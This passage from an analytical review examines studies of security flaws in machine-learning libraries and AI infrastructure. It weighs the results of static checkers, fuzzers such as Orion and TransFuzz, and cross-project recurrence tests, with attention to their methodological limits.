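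Even this may overstate the tools' success. The tool identified the right weakness type in only one of the eight tool-file pairs. In one TensorFlow file, the developers had fixed a stack overflow by giving each thread a larger stack. Flawfinder flagged a line they changed because it contains `StrCat`, a function that joins pieces of text, but it warned of a different problem, overflows when joining text.

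Shiri Harzevili and colleagues give several reasons for the misses. Flawfinder and RATS recognise more than 200 dangerous C and C++ functions, but the flaws in these libraries seldom come from those functions. None of the five tools can interpret the libraries' own macros, such as the ones TensorFlow uses for checks. In many cases a tool would also have to trace a value from the function a user calls in Python to the C++ code that relies on it. One heap overflow in TensorFlow occurs because the code assumes that one input has at least two dimensions and another at least three. The code states this assumption in a comment but doesn't enforce it.

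One missed memory leak is in TensorFlow's PNG decoder, which allocates memory and then runs a series of checks. If a damaged image fails a check, the macro that performs it exits the function and skips the line that frees the memory. To detect the leak, a bug checker would have to recognise that the macro can exit the function and that the skipped line frees the memory. The leak also shows that adding a check can introduce a flaw.

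Some of the misses come from the test itself. The researchers use "vulnerability" for any software defect, including logical and performance problems, and they switched off warnings without a clear link to security. The paper also contradicts itself on whether they read warnings outside the lines that a fix changed, which matters because fixing a missing check may only add lines. The paper cites an earlier test on ordinary C programs that found detection rates between 20% and 53%, but that test used other methods, so not all of the gap reflects a difference between the two kinds of software.

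The tools caught 2 of the 86 integer overflows and none of the 45 race conditions, 43 memory leaks or 34 null-pointer errors. A scan without warnings from tools like these is therefore almost no evidence that a machine-learning library is safe. The test supports the case for library-specific rules, but it did not include any, so it did not measure how much they would help.

### Fuzzers that start from past flaws

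Fuzzers have found more bugs. In *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues (2023) built a fuzzer called Orion from 376 records of past flaws, 278 from TensorFlow's advisories and 98 from PyTorch's issues. They turned the kinds of input that had triggered these flaws into rules for generating tests. Some rules make two arguments inconsistent, for example by giving two tensors mismatched shapes. Others supply extreme values, such as a huge integer, a negative one or an empty list. Orion tests each function 1,000 times and looks for crashes and for different results on a CPU and a GPU.

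On the newest releases at the time, Orion reported 135 flaws, and developers confirmed 76. Of these, 69 were new, and PyTorch's developers had fixed 7 by the time the paper appeared. The researchers call all the flaws vulnerabilities, but their keywords for finding past PyTorch flaws included "slow" and "wrong result", and under TensorFlow's current policy a crash caused by an illegal argument would rarely count as one.

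A cause's share of past records was a poor guide to where new flaws would turn up. The researchers present mismatched arguments as a major root cause and a main reason for building Orion, yet its mismatch rules found only 8 flaws in the two libraries. The rule that supplies very large integers found 16 in TensorFlow alone. One likely explanation is that mismatches had already attracted attention, so developers had repaired many of them.

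Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also compared Orion with older fuzzers on older releases. Orion found more flaws than any of them in TensorFlow 2.3.0 and 2.4.0 and in PyTorch 1.7.0. In PyTorch 1.8.0 it found 34, while DeepREL, a fuzzer that reuses one function's test inputs on related functions, found 75. The abstract reports Orion's 90% lead over DeepREL on version 1.7.0 but not the 1.8.0 result.

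In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replaced handwritten rules with a language model. Their tool, TransFuzz, reads 7,466 old PyTorch issues and their fixes. For each issue, the model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way to detect it. TransFuzz then looks for functions with a similar purpose, writes a test for each, and has a model judge whether any apparent bug is real.

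Reusing old bug reports helps most with silent bugs, which give a wrong result without raising an error, because an old report often contains a way to recognise the right answer. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of which had been there for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have exposed only one of the 31.

The judging step is necessary because most apparent bugs are false alarms. In one set of test programs the researchers checked, only 28% had found a real bug. PyTorch once gave different results for *a* × *b* and *b* × *a* in a compiled program, which was a real bug. The same test fails every time on the function that computes remainders, but that is a false alarm because 7 ÷ 3 and 3 ÷ 7 should have different remainders.

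TransFuzz found 79 bugs, 48 of them crashes. Twelve of the bugs received CVE identifiers, with severity scores of at most 4.8 out of 10. Its advantage in finding crashes depends on the competitor. In PyTorch 2.6 it found 25 crashes and the best rival found 7, but in version 2.2 it found 22 and Pathfinder, a specialised crash finder, found 24. The researchers also deliberately included the functions in which TransFuzz had found its bugs, which favours TransFuzz in the comparison.

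Fuzzers guided in other ways also do well. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, which uses earlier results to adjust its tests. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes FlashFuzz, which favours inputs that reach code it has not yet run.

| Fuzzer | What guides it | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
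| Orion | Rules from 376 past records | 135 | 76 (56%) |
| FUEL | Results of earlier tests | 104 | 93 (89%) |
| FlashFuzz | Code coverage | – | About 87% |

These rates can't be used to rank the tools, because the teams tested different releases and many of Orion's reports were still unanswered. But the bugs that FUEL and FlashFuzz found show that a fuzzer can do well without rules drawn from a catalogue of vulnerabilities. The best evidence that old bug reports help is the silent bugs TransFuzz found, because those reports supplied something the other methods lack.

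A fair test of the historical rules would run the same fuzzer with and without them. Testing on known bugs is another option, but it has the same sampling problems. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) collected its known bugs by filtering issues by label and keyword, then adding 179 of TensorFlow's security records.

### Whether bugs recur in other projects

If a mistake in one project often appears in similar ones, past records can help a project that has none of its own. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared 100 PyTorch issues. Bugs in functions with similar purposes and triggers tended to be detectable in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.56. The same model wrote all the descriptions from the same reports, which probably raised the correlation. The significance test also treats 9,900 comparisons as independent, although 100 issues form only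 4,950 different pairs and each issue appears in 99 of them.

Moving the PyTorch patterns to other libraries had mixed results. TransFuzz found 19 crashes in Huawei's MindSpore library but only 4 in TensorFlow. The researchers list two of those four as coming from an old TensorFlow issue, and suggest that the conditions for a crash differ between PyTorch and TensorFlow. Years of fuzzing may also have removed many of the easier crashes from TensorFlow. *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (2024) aims at transfer from old libraries to new ones, and its fuzzer also found seven bugs in PyTorch.

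Zhang and colleagues, who labelled 409 bugs in five agent frameworks, tested for recurrence more directly. They took 35 of the bugs and looked for each one in the current versions of the other four frameworks. They first searched for an existing report of the same bug and, if there was none, rewrote the triggering code for the new framework and ran it. If that did not reproduce the bug, they searched for a report of the same pattern of failure in a different component or context.

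Of the 35 bugs, 16 (46%) recurred in at least one other framework. The search found 29 matches: 4 reports of the same bug, 11 reproductions with rewritten code and 14 looser variants. But 35 bugs and four frameworks make 140 possible matches, so the match rate was about 21%, or 11% without the variants.

The figure for agent-framework bugs in general is probably lower than 46%. The researchers chose some of the 35 at random, but for bugs triggered by particular inputs or operations, they preferred those involving features that the frameworks share. They say they were not trying to estimate how common the bugs are.

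They reported the 11 reproduced bugs to the frameworks' developers. By the time of the paper, the developers had fixed one, community members had confirmed or proposed fixes for six, and maintainers had treated four as limits of the design or offered another solution. In one of those four, LangChain lost the details of tool calls when it saved a conversation, and the maintainers advised moving to a newer memory system. Whether a recurring behaviour is a bug depends partly on what the second project's developers promise.

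Dong and colleagues looked for recurring vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. Of the 251 they collected, 232 had enough public detail to compare how they worked. The four most widespread patterns, which include bypassed access controls and unsafe loading of saved models, cover 49 of the 232, or 21%. Recurrence is common enough to be worth checking for after each disclosure, though most of the vulnerabilities fall outside these four patterns.

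In the test of their system, InfraScope, a single flaw in how LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models, loads files led to 12 matches in three other projects. The researchers had picked flaws in projects with similar counterparts, so this is a favourable test. They ran two other tools on the same task:

| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Share of the 69 known real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
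| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 35% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 25 | 39 | 36% |
| Vulnhalla, a static checker with a language model to filter its warnings | 10 | 16 | 14% |

The three tools together found at most 59 real flaws, so at least ten of the 69 must have come from other sources. There may be more flaws that nobody found, in which case all three percentages are too high. Stronger language models than DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers used, are now available and would probably miss fewer flaws. InfraScope missed several flaws because it stopped after three rounds of inspection. It reported them when it ran more rounds, at about three times the cost.

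InfraScope's false alarms mostly came from misjudging who controls an input. For example, it flagged a notebook feature in a robotics simulator because the feature runs whatever code the user types, which is its purpose. The code matched a vulnerability pattern, but the input came from the user, not an attacker. Defenders who use past vulnerabilities as a checklist will also have to decide, for each match, whether an attacker could control the input.

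### How long the findings last

The older and newer datasets seem to contain very different kinds of flaws. In the seven-library study, which ended in September 2021, memory and numerical errors made up 62% of the records. The 410 vulnerabilities in the test of static checkers are similar, with integer overflows at 21%, race conditions at 11% and memory leaks at 10%. The full list of their weakness types includes no injection flaws or unsafe loading of stored objects, and the closest entry to access control is a single flaw in managing credentials.

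Injection, unsafe loading and bypassed access controls are prominent instead in the newer collections by Dong and colleagues and by Shifat and colleagues.

Most of this difference probably comes from the software itself. Much of the code in TensorFlow and PyTorch is C++, in which programmers manage memory themselves and integers have a fixed size. More than half of the 688 infrastructure projects that Dong and colleagues examined are mainly in Python, which manages memory and integer size automatically. Servers also handle requests from users with different permissions, so they can have access-control flaws that a matrix multiplication function cannot.

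Recent finds in the same libraries also show that the old kinds of bug persist. TransFuzz found 48 crashes, 29 of them in 2025 releases of PyTorch or in TensorFlow 2.18. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that found 13 unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that gave no sign of failure. Both tools look for certain kinds of bug, so their results don't show how common those kinds are.

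Definitions also explain some of the difference. For example, unsafe loading became easier to count as a vulnerability in PyTorch once the library offered a protected way to load models. The flaws that InfraScope matched in other projects involve much the same risk.

No study has labelled the same libraries in both periods with the same categories, so nobody can quantify the change between them. A study could do this for PyTorch by applying the 2021 search patterns and categories to its commits from 2025 and 2026. Until then, it is safer to read the older findings as describing numerical libraries than as describing machine-learning software in 2021.

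The kinds of mistakes these studies list have stayed more useful than the percentages they report. Missing checks on tensor shapes, sizes that overflow 32 bits and unreleased memory are still worth testing for in any library that does arithmetic in C++. A company that runs a model server or an agent needs a second list of things to check, starting with who can reach the service, which files it loads and what its tools are allowed to do.

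### What the shares cannot tell a practitioner

A category's share of a dataset is the probability that a recorded vulnerability is of that kind, but someone who runs a system wants to know how likely it is to contain a vulnerability at all. If one library has 30 memory errors among 100 records and another has 300 among 1,000, the share is 30% in both. The risk to a particular system depends on the installed version, the functions it calls and whether outsiders can supply the inputs to those functions, which these datasets don't record.

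Category counts also leave out severity, so a category can rank first because it contains many minor crashes. The 12 CVEs from TransFuzz, none scored above 4.8, would add 12 records to a dataset, while the 2026 flaw in PyTorch's protected loading, scored at 8.8, would add one.

The share of flaws in each category also does not show which ones attackers will use, because a typical dataset has too few exploited cases to compare categories. Attackers need only one usable flaw, and it may belong to a rare category.

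The shares and totals don't show which library is safer either, since they depend on who looked for flaws and how researchers searched the records. Orion offers a rough check because it applied one method to both TensorFlow and PyTorch. It reported 97 flaws across 4,037 TensorFlow functions and 38 across 1,751 PyTorch functions, or 24 and 22 per thousand. The rates for confirmed flaws alone are 12 and 15, which reverses the order.

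The check is imperfect, because the researchers counted functions in older releases than those where they found the flaws, and Orion's TensorFlow functions include many internal ones. TransFuzz's results are very different, with 25 crashes in PyTorch and 4 in TensorFlow, but most of its patterns came from PyTorch. Someone choosing between the two libraries would learn more from how quickly each project fixes reported flaws and what it promises to protect.

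### Questions to ask of any such study

- Which software does it cover, does it count bugs in a library or in programs that use one, and when did the collection end?
- Where did the researchers search, with which words, and what would that search have missed?
- What made a bug a vulnerability, and who was the assumed attacker?
- Does the ranking change without the largest project, or if two similar categories are merged?
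- How often did two people agree on the labels before they discussed them?
- Did anyone run the code to confirm a sample of the records?
- Has a tool built on the findings found new flaws, and did it do better than the same tool without them?
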